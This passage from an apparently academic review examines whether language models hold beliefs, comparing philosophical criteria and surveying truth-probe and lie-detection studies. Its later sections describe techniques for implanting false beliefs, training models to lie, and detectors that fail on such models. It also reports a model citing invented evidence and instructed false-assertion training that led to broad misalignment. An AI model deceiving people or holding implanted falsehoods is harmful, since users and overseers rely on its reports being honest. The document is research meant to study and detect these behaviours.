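Herrmann and Levinstein decline to add a standard for how a model's beliefs should change over time. Philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time, and techniques for comparing a model's beliefs across time were undeveloped when they wrote. They also see no reason to demand stability during training, since the point of training is to change the model. They are more sympathetic to a requirement within one conversation, where a model takes in new information without any change to its weights. The requirement might be that new information should not usually make the model drop what it believes.

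Dies and colleagues turned a related idea into a measurement. A model might give the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They define the stability of a believed statement P as the share of the other statements *x* that the model does not reject for which

Pr(P | *x*) > *t*,

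where *t* is the lowest probability that the probe gives to any statement it classifies as believed. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, but 0.71 for medical treatments and 0.74 for word definitions.

To test whether this stability score predicts behaviour, they paired statements with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user disagree with the model three times. The model's confidence in its original answer moved more, on average, for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. A high score is not always good, because a model that kept a false belief against all evidence would also score highly.

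*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they deliberate. Much like Goldstein and Levinstein, the paper suggests that it will sometimes be useful to attribute beliefs to a model in a particular conversation. On that view, opposite beliefs at the end of two conversations need not mean that a single believer has contradicted itself.

### How the lists compare

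*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets out conditions for representation in general. It argues that a system's internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman compares such a state to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available where it was printed. If you navigate by the map, your behaviour depends on its information about the streets, not its information about the ink. If you could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would carry the same information, but you could not exploit that information.

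Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and does not say whether they are necessary. The behaviour should be robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. Yetman also objects to Harding tying representation to a single task, because a city map should help explain how you get from anywhere in the city to anywhere else.

*Use and usability* sorts scientists' uses of the term "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a form the system could use. Scientists often test the form with a linear probe. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. The paper does not rank the levels, because each suits different research. Under this classification, a successful linear truth probe shows at most Level 2 representation.

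| | Harding | Herrmann and Levinstein | Yetman | *Use and usability* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | representation of a property, relative to a task | belief | representation of any feature | representation, as various fields understand it |
| Connection with the facts | information | accuracy | information | Level 1 |
| Accessible form | no separate condition, but plausible probes stand in for the later layers | uniformity, for the sake of human interpreters | exploitability | Level 2 |
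| Effect on the system | use | use | behaviour and role | Level 3 |
| Logic and sameness of meaning | no condition | coherence | no condition | no condition |
| Range of subjects or tasks | one task | uniformity | robust behaviour across tasks | depends on the researcher's purpose |
| Possibility of error | misrepresentation | no separate condition | no condition | no place at Level 1, possible at Levels 2 and 3 |

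Only Herrmann and Levinstein require coherence. Yetman suggests that accuracy, coherence and uniformity may be conditions on belief but not on representation in general, and that Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use should specify more exactly what role the state must play. The last row of the table shows a real disagreement.

### Is the possibility of error a separate condition?

Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent because we want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) agree, writing in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." But their test is easier to pass than Harding's. They would copy information about a property from one input's activations into another's and see whether the model becomes predictably more likely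 to treat the second input as having the property. This shows that researchers can cause an error, whereas Harding's *correct* intervention can show whether the state caused errors the model made on its own.

Someone wearing glasses that flip the visual scene reaches to the left for a cup that is on the right. Their brain still carries just as much information about where the cup is, so nothing has gone wrong at Level 1 in *Use and usability*. To call this a misrepresentation, we have to consider what the brain state is for, or how the rest of the brain responds to it.

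Yetman drops the condition for three reasons. First, whether a representation leads to success depends on how the system uses it, so a driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost. Second, an inaccurate representation can lead to success, as when a driver uses only highways and the map gets every other street wrong. Third, knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false. For example, nobody can know that Toronto is in Peru.

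The driving examples show that accuracy alone does not explain success and inaccuracy alone does not explain failure. They do not show that a map could be incapable of error. The highway example even depends on the map being wrong about the other streets. The example of knowledge is harder to reconcile with Harding's criterion. But the criterion applies to a pattern of activations over many inputs and requires only that some state in the pattern could be false, so other states in it can still amount to knowledge.

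Herrmann and Levinstein agree that beliefs can be false, but they consider a separate condition for this redundant. They argue that a model that represents truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. Researchers who test whether the model uses this representation already check what happens when they switch the truth values.

The first step is correct, but it assumes that the model represents *truth*, which the standards are supposed to establish. A state could instead register whether most people would agree with a sentence. It would be accurate on settled facts, and fairly coherent, because people who agree with a sentence usually reject its negation. It could work equally well for cities and for plants. The model could also rely on it to predict text, and pushing the state for "Paris is in France" towards disagreement would then make the model's answers worse. The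 state would do well on all four standards. But if most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the state would correctly register agreement with that sentence, even though the sentence is false.

Switching the values shows that the model relies on the state, but not that the state is about truth. We can say that the switched state has the wrong *truth* value only if we have already decided that it is about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein combine the standards because they know that other properties can look like truth. Their argument for redundancy depends on the combination having ruled those properties out.

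*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes the same difficulty for networks in general. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two shapes are the same, except for one pair of different shapes. We could say that it runs a simple procedure for detecting sameness and misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly runs a more complicated procedure that treats the pair as an exception. The complicated description fits the network better, so to find an error we must prefer the simpler one despite its worse fit. We might prefer it because simpler descriptions may be better for prediction, or because the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Landau and Keren treat the underlying question, the disjunction problem, as one that any theory of representation must face.

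Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that their reason for requiring accuracy answers this objection. If truth explains the model's success better than popular agreement does, the state is better described as representing truth. But comparing the two explanations requires cases where truth and popular agreement differ, and Herrmann and Levinstein's tests of accuracy mostly use questions that the model should get right. They allow for test sets on which a model probably has false beliefs, but expect to need them only rarely. Harding's *correct* intervention provides some of the missing evidence. Suppose a model says that Australia's parliament meets in Sydney, but names the right city when we push its state for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" towards "false". That would be evidence that the state had the wrong truth value, provided that giving true answers is the right measure of the model's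 performance. So the condition is worth testing separately when we don't yet know whether a state is about truth, though it is redundant once we know that it is.

### Real but untidy beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein chose their standards partly for their usefulness to us, so a model might have real beliefs that fail them. Suppose a model tracks truth in one way for geography, in another for arithmetic and in a third for medicine, and relies on all of them. It would do badly on the uniformity standard. But whether it believes that Toronto is in Canada does not seem to depend on how it handles arithmetic, or on whether a researcher can find one probe that works for both subjects. On dispositional accounts of belief, the internal arrangement would not matter as long as the model reacted in the right ways.

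Herrmann and Levinstein accept much of this. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. They do not think it would be useful to credit the model with a representation of truth if we could not predict where to look for its belief about each new sentence. They also point out that a model can meet the standards to different degrees, and that a representation that looks untidy now may turn out to be uniform when researchers have better methods.

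This is a fair reply about when probes can tell us what a model believes, but it does not answer whether the model has beliefs. On their view, a model's representation could become more belief-like because researchers had invented a better decoder, even if the model had not changed. That would be strange if being belief-like were a fact about the model alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever wants it, but they also hold that the network has its own internal structure for explanations to match. A similar distinction would help here, because use depends mainly on the model, while uniformity depends on both the model and its interpreters.

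Chalmers proposes a category wider than belief, "generalized propositional attitudes", which would include a mouse's map-like sense of where things are and perhaps even a thermostat's representation of the temperature. Researchers could then study a model's messy states without first deciding whether they are beliefs. But we would learn much less about a model from the wider term, since it may also apply to thermostats.

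A model's answers may also be less coherent than whatever underlies them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* considers a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1, which would be a good bet at that probability. The most capable models showed this kind of inconsistency much less. For weaker models, the paper found that answers to differently framed questions could sometimes be interpreted as measurements of a single underlying quantity on mismatched scales. If so, the model has something like one credence but reports it inconsistently, and a researcher who looked only at its answers would underrate its coherence.

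## Decoding experiments: accuracy and uniformity

Researchers test a probe's accuracy on sentences it was not trained on, and its uniformity on topics it was not trained on. A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, so a good score is evidence about the model only if the probe could not have reached that score without information from the model.

### How much of the score is the probe's

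John Hewitt's essay *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares a probe to a neural network trained on a camera's photographs. The network can learn to classify the photographs without the camera having learned to do so. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring the probe's own contribution with a control task, which keeps the same activations but replaces the labels with random ones.

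In their main example, the probe's real task is to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they drew a tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it wherever that word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. No language model could have learned these tags in advance. A probe that gets them right in new sentences must have memorized which tag goes with which word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

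selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on activations from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the network was so good at memorizing that its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on the real tags and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

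A control task measures a narrow ability. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a lookup table that returned the tag each word had in the training sentences would do very well on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task also fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can recognize individual words from the activations. This may explain why Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the input and perhaps preserves the identity of each word better. Researchers still rely on control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity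 as the check on whether a high score reflects the model.

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, but a probe can also be too simple. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and trained probes to predict, from any point in the reasoning, which of the four options the model would finally choose. A linear probe, which reads the activations at a single token, was right 31.85% of the time, barely better than guessing. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines them, was right 87.98% of the time. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token, so a probe has to learn which tokens to read. If they had tried only the linear probe, they might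 have concluded that the answer couldn't be decoded.

To check that the attention probe was not working out the answers itself, they trained an identical one on random labels, and it scored 28.24%, about chance. This control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's. Random labels contain no information about the model's answers, so a probe trained on them would score near chance on new questions however powerful it was. The range of questions is better evidence that the information came from the model. They cover subjects from history to computer programming, and a small probe is unlikely to have learned enough about all of them from a few thousand examples.

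The labels in this experiment were the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the probe's score measures its agreement with the model, not with the facts. That avoids one difficulty with truth probes, but it doesn't show that the probe detects beliefs, because a probe could also predict the answer of a model that intended to answer falsely.

### Testing truth probes on new topics

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) was one of the first supervised studies of truth in language models. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs some notion of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. For example, a text is more likely to call a claim an old misconception after "The sun orbits the Earth" than after a true sentence.

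Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they used tables of reliable data to write true sentences, then made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote well-known facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

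The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers and about a million adjustable weights, and Hewitt and Liang's results give reason to distrust probes of this kind. Azaria and Mitchell took two precautions. They always trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so memorizing facts about cities could not help it with animals. They also trained it on randomly shuffled labels, and it fitted only 62.5% of them, compared with 86.4% of the real labels. They infer that the probe could not simply memorize the data, although they also trained it for only five passes through the sentences.

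On the held-out topics, probes on the best layer of OPT-6.7b averaged 71% accuracy, and those on the best layer of Llama 2 7B averaged 83%. Accuracy varied widely by topic, with the Llama 2 probe correctly classifying 92% of sentences about cities but only 69% of those about chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the models' training data contained less about elements. If so, the low score reflects the model's lack of knowledge and should not count against the accuracy standard, which applies only where we expect the model to know the answer. But nobody separately measured what the models knew about elements, so a poor probe could also explain the low score.

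The probe was not simply detecting probable sentences. OPT-6.7b gave "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times higher than "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", partly because short sentences are more probable than long ones. The probe gave the first a score of 0.03 and the second a score of 0.90. Its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself. It classified about 70% of them as true, while people judged that fewer than half were. Raising the score needed to call a sentence true increased accuracy to between 65% and 71%. These statements matter most for lie detection, and they are less tidy than sentences made from tables.

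### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results. They then negated some of the sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that had found the model's representation of truth should have easily classified the negated sentences correctly. The ranges below cover the three layers they tested.

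| Test sentences | Training sentences | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | the other topics, almost no negations | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | the other topics, almost no negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated | all the original topics, plus negations from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have been right about a negated sentence exactly when it was wrong about the original, so it would have scored about 18% on scientific facts. The actual probes scored between these two figures. They seem to have responded mainly to something that "not" doesn't change, such as whether the things mentioned in the sentence go together.

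The last row shows that more data did not solve the problem. These probes were trained on every original sentence about scientific facts, with its correct label, and on hundreds of correctly labelled negations about companies, but they classified only 53–60% of the negated facts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found some other feature that goes along with truth in the training sentences. They expected training on many more negations to produce a better probe, but not to remove the underlying difficulty.

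### Why clean data leave rivals in place

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the difficulty to a well-known failure in image recognition. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognize grass and sand instead of the animals, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. The remedy is to add photographs of cows on beaches.

Separating truth from a rival property requires sentences that are true but lack the property, or that have it but are false. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but widely believed, so it helps to separate truth from common belief, provided that the model has learned that the capital is Canberra. Researchers must also be able to label each sentence as true or false, which rules out vague or disputed ones such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The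 remaining sentences concern settled questions, and the true ones are usually also accepted by scientists and easy to check, which makes it hard to separate truth from these two properties.

Adding misconceptions to the dataset does not separate truth from "accepted by the scientific community", because scientists reject misconceptions too. To separate them, researchers would need a sentence that scientists accept but that the researchers know is false. The hardest rival property to rule out is "what careful researchers would label as true". No training sentence can separate this from truth, because wherever the two differ, the researchers' label is wrong. Cleaning the dataset reduces the number of wrong labels by keeping sentences on which truth and careful opinion agree, so it does not separate them either.

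Wrong labels can raise the measured accuracy of a probe that detects something other than truth. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, labelled as true. People commonly say this, but it is not clearly true, so a probe that detects common belief matches the label better than one that detects truth.

A probe's scores may also fail to match the model's degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who makes excellent forecasts of share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they don't express his opinions, which still guide his own investments. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, whatever the model's own view may be. So a score of 0.9 is the probe's estimate of the label given the activations, and we need more evidence before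 we can call it the model's credence.

### Plain sentences and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, investigated why probes fail on "not". They wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial sentences about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They also wrote reversed versions of these sets by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller". They then looked at how the activations of three sizes of Llama 2 separated the true sentences from the false ones in each set.

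Their explanation is that the activations may reflect both truth and some other property, such as close association, that goes along with truth in one set and against it in the other. A small model shows how this works. Suppose that *t* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and that *a* is +1 if the sentence pairs a city with the country people associate with it and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a linear probe gives these properties the weights α and β, so that its score is

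*z* = α*t* + β*a*.

"Paris is in France" is true and pairs associated places, while "Paris is in Peru" is false and pairs places that are not associated. In plain sentences like these, *a* always equals *t*, so the score is (α + β)*t*. The probe classifies them all correctly as long as α + β is positive, so they cannot determine how much of the weight should go to truth. In sentences with "not", *a* is always the opposite of *t*, because "Paris is not in France" is false but still pairs associated places. The score is then (α − β)*t*, and if β is larger than α, the probe gets every one of these sentences wrong.

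The same model predicts how the direction that separates true from false plain sentences should relate to the direction that separates true from false negated ones. The two directions will be nearly opposite if association dominates, at right angles if truth and association affect the activations equally strongly, and nearly the same if truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark found all three patterns in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The directions for sentences about cities and for their negations were opposite in its early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in its later layers. "Larger than" and "smaller than" sentences separated in opposite directions in this model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. The reversal that Poulis and colleagues found at layers 4 to 10 of a newer Llama model fits this account.

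Only the truth component predicts the labels in both a set of statements and its opposite, so training a probe on both should help, and it did. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, some with "larger" and some with "smaller", were more than 95% accurate on sentences about Spanish words. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so this is good evidence of uniformity across simple statements.

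Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes detect likely text rather than truth. Among negated sentences, the likelier ones tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest Llama 2 model rates "France" as the most probable country. The researchers trained further probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. These did well on the plain Spanish sentences, where probable sentences are nearly always true, but worse than chance where the likelier sentences tend to be false. The truth probes were therefore using more than likelihood. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because all the sentences were uncontroversial, they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

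Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, whose classifier Keller and Eisenmann describe, found in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of activation space. True statements lie on the same side along one direction whether or not they contain "not", but they lie on opposite sides along the other direction depending on whether they are negated. A probe trained only on plain statements mixes the two directions, which explains why it fails on negations. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Their classifier, which relies on this structure, detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

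A classifier that always combines the same two directions in the same way is still one method, so needing two directions does not by itself violate uniformity. But the result shows that researchers must know which properties interfere with truth before they can remove them. Negation is easy to think of, and there may be others that nobody has tested.

### One boundary for many tasks

Most of these studies used short factual sentences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether a single linear boundary could separate correct from incorrect text across much more varied tasks. They first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often tempt people into false answers. It was 82% accurate on new questions of the same kind but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, barely above chance. Asking the model whether each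 answer was correct worked better, at 63%.

They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which cover three other kinds of task: answering short questions, summarizing articles and completing passages. Average accuracy rose to about 70% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 65% for asking the model, and reached 77% for Mistral 7B. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, whereas adding new kinds of task generally improved the results.

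The method of finding the direction also made a difference. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary training, which adjusts the direction to fit the labels, with a technique of Marks and Tegmark's that takes the average activations for correct texts and subtracts the average for incorrect ones:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

This calculation does not fit any further details of the training set, and on Mistral it carried over to new tasks better than ordinary training (77% versus 72%).

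Liu and colleagues treat these results as a positive sign that a universal boundary exists, but an accuracy of 70%, where guessing gives 50%, is modest support for that. It is also unclear whether the boundary concerns truth. A correct summary fits the article, and a correct ending to a story makes sense, even though nothing in the story happened. The boundary may therefore separate good responses from bad ones. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong answers for many of the datasets that had none, so differences in style from the original answers could have helped the probes. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the direction they found.

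### Newer models and changing contexts

Later work supports the claim that truth is decodable in many models but complicates the idea of a single axis from false to true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes on 16 models to find one direction for "is true" and another for "is false". If the two were exact opposites, their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, would be −1. It was higher for every kind of probe, and highest for the kind that worked best on new data. So moving away from "true" does not always mean moving towards "false", as we would expect if some sentences are neither. A probe that must choose between two labels cannot show that a sentence is neither. Like the results on negation, these findings suggest that we should look for a small set of directions.

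Researchers still use probes like Azaria and Mitchell's to measure what a model knows. *LUMOS* (2026) appends each of the four possible answers to a multiple-choice question, scores the results with such a probe, and takes the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Comparing answers to the same question removes many differences in topic and wording, which makes the task easier than judging isolated sentences. But properties other than truth could still explain the scores, because the highest-scoring answer may be the one that people most often give.

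A model almost never processes a sentence on its own, so a probe's reading of a claim should also change appropriately with the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a claim and measured how a truth probe's reading changed. The reading for "Anna is at home" should rise after "Anna is in her kitchen", fall after "Anna is at the office", and stay the same after an irrelevant sentence. The study found that context does affect the readings, but often when it shouldn't. A probe that is accurate on isolated sentences can therefore be less reliable in a conversation.

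Some shifts are appropriate. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python in which DeepSeek-R1 at first reasoned as though the question concerned an older version, and the probe gave the answer for that version a probability of about 90%. The model then identified the version specified in the question as Python 3, and both its written reasoning and the probe's reading moved to the correct answer. Without further training, probes trained on the 57 subjects also worked to some extent on harder material. They predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to graduate-level science questions with 68% accuracy, and those for another model, GPT-OSS 120B, reached 51%. These figures probably understate how well the method transfers, because they average over the whole course of the reasoning, including early stages when the model may not yet have settled on an answer that a probe could find.

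A direction that transfers between topics can still fail when the model's reasons for speaking change. *Did You Lie?* tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes. When a prompt told the models to lie, the detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they held a belief different from the one they expressed. Both probes were much less accurate on these models, as was the detector that relied on the probabilities of the models' words. A lie detector would be most useful on such models, but good scores on prompted lies did not predict how the probes would perform on them.

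## Experiments on false beliefs: does the reading follow the model or the world?

Imagine two perfect detectors that read a model's activations, one for whether a sentence is true and one for whether the model believes it. They agree on every sentence that the model judges correctly. If the model is right about 970 of 1,000 test sentences, the truth detector scores 100% against the truth labels and the belief detector scores 97%. Real probes often score lower than both, so a good score does not show which detector a probe resembles. To find out, we have to test the probe on the 30 sentences that the model gets wrong.

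A truth detector could still work on those 30 sentences. For example, a model might encode the right capital of Australia in its middle layers and then rely on a stronger association with Sydney. A probe might also detect what the model is about to assert, which need not be what it believes. This table gives the correct reading for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in four situations:

| Situation | Truth detector | Belief detector | Assertion detector |
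|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes the capital is Canberra and answers sincerely | false | false | false |
| The model believes it is Sydney and answers sincerely | false | true | true |
| The model believes it is Canberra but plays a character who thinks it is Sydney | false | false | true |
| The model believes it is Sydney but plays a character who thinks it is Canberra | false | true | false |

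Researchers mostly train truth probes on sentences that the model gets right and has no reason to deny, where all three detectors agree. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe trained only where a model answers truthfully cannot separate the correct answer from the model's own output. Researchers can tell what such a probe has learned only by testing it where the model is wrong or insincere.

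### A model's own mistakes

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers from three small models, such as "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession. Then they let the model continue writing after its answer to see whether it would retract it. The models rarely did. The highest rate was 26%, for Llama 3.1 8B on one of two sets of questions.

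Yang and Jia also trained linear probes on right and wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions and applied them to these mistakes. The readings predicted poorly whether an answer was correct, but predicted much better whether the model would retract it. Although the probes were trained on truth labels, their readings on the model's mistakes followed something about the model. Yang and Jia call this the model's momentary belief, and contrast it with the knowledge the model shows when asked directly.

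Association could also explain the result. Clinton represented New York in the Senate, and a strong link between the name and the place might produce the answer, raise the probe's reading and keep the model from retracting it. It is also unclear which belief to attribute to a model that says Clinton was born in New York in one conversation and gives the right birthplace in another.

### Training false facts into a model

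Natural mistakes are hard to study because researchers must first work out what the model believes. They can instead choose a falsehood and try to make the model believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others concerned earlier events or were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, which they call egregious, contradicted basic knowledge. One of these was that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

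They compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** They put a persuasive account of the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation.
- **Mechanistic editing.** They altered the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** Another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact is true. They trained the model further on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

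To measure how deep the resulting belief was, they first tested whether it generalized. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should account for it when estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Prompted models and document-trained models usually did this, but not in practical tasks when the false fact was egregious. Edited models mostly failed, often picking up only one aspect of the false fact.

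The second test was robustness. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while document-trained models mostly maintained it, and some cited invented evidence to persuade the other model. Giving a document-trained reasoning model more time to think made little difference, and it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

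The egregious facts were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Training generally worked better for facts that were more plausible to the original model. The probability that the model gave to the false option before training explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

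### What probes read after implantation

Slocum and colleagues then trained probes on 200 true and false quiz answers about general knowledge and applied them to the implanted facts. They counted a success when the probe classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false. After document training, this happened for most of the facts, but not the egregious ones. Although the probe was trained on labels that reflected what is actually true, its readings on these topics followed the model's training. A detector of truth would not have changed its reading, because cakes still bake at 350°F.

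But prompting also reversed the readings, even though prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A reading can therefore reverse without the kind of belief that the model would keep when challenged. The reversal could reflect a momentary judgement, or the model could be registering what it has been instructed to treat as true.

Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any direction in activation space could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 implanted false facts, 20 implanted true facts and 20 facts it already knew. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's training text ends and only two of the five about earlier events.

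Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe can distinguish a claim from others without the model disbelieving it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. A model could fully believe a claim it had been trained on only in excited prose, and its activations might still reflect that style.

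### A belief or a way of answering?

Training a model to assert a claim may not make the model believe it. *Did You Lie?* describes the possibility that the model has only acquired a "conditioned reflex", with no internal sense that its answer is false.

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues found that the effect of training depended on its form. When they put a notice at the top of every document warning that its contents were false, the model's belief in the egregious facts weakened, but the notice had little effect on its belief in the others. When they instead trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the false fact was true, it no longer showed the belief once they removed the instruction. They suggest that this training changed the model's role-playing but not its ordinary answers.

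Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, made a related comparison with Qwen3.6-27B and 12 false claims about recent events. For one dataset, they generated answers by instructing a model to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the claim was true. They removed the instructions before training, so both datasets simply taught the model to assert the claim. To measure what they call surviving belief in the true fact, they used a truth probe's scores:

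surviving belief = (mean score of the true statements − mean score of the false ones) / (standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts).

A positive value means that the true version still ranks higher. After training on the instructed answers, the model asserted the false claims, but the true version still outranked them by an amount that varied from claim to claim. After training on the coherent stories, the value was negative for most claims. Two models can therefore give the same false answer with readings of opposite sign, as we would expect if one had learned only what to say.

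The difference also predicted behaviour on other subjects. Earlier work had shown that training on harmful material in one field can make a model misaligned, or broadly harmful, in others. Here, the more a model's readings still favoured the truth, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions (for the instructed data, the correlation was 0.96 on one set and 0.77 on another). The stories caused less misalignment than the instructed answers for 11 of the 12 claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that asserting what it does not believe makes a model misaligned. Twelve claims is a small sample, and a correlation cannot establish that cause, but the probe evidently detects something that affects behaviour beyond the topic itself.

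Their experiments with wrong answers in arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports show the risk of relying on any single measure. The trained models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones higher probability on multiple-choice questions. The truth probe became increasingly worse at distinguishing the wrong answers from the right ones. We would attribute different beliefs to the same model depending on which of these measures we used.

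Another weakness of behavioural tests is that researchers can train a model to pass them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a single model that believes any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag before it. They measured how often the model acted on a new fact without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. When challenged repeatedly, the model gave up these facts more readily than models trained on a single fact gave up theirs. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag raised the rate further, but they warn that this may have taught it to stop citing the tag without making it believe the facts more deeply.

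They therefore also examined the model with the Jacobian lens, which needs no truth labels. It translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed text that relied on a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained model, these words came up no more often than when it recalled true facts. This suggests that the trained model was not internally rejecting the claim. But a model that went along with the tag without assessing the fact might not produce such words either.

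### Playing a character

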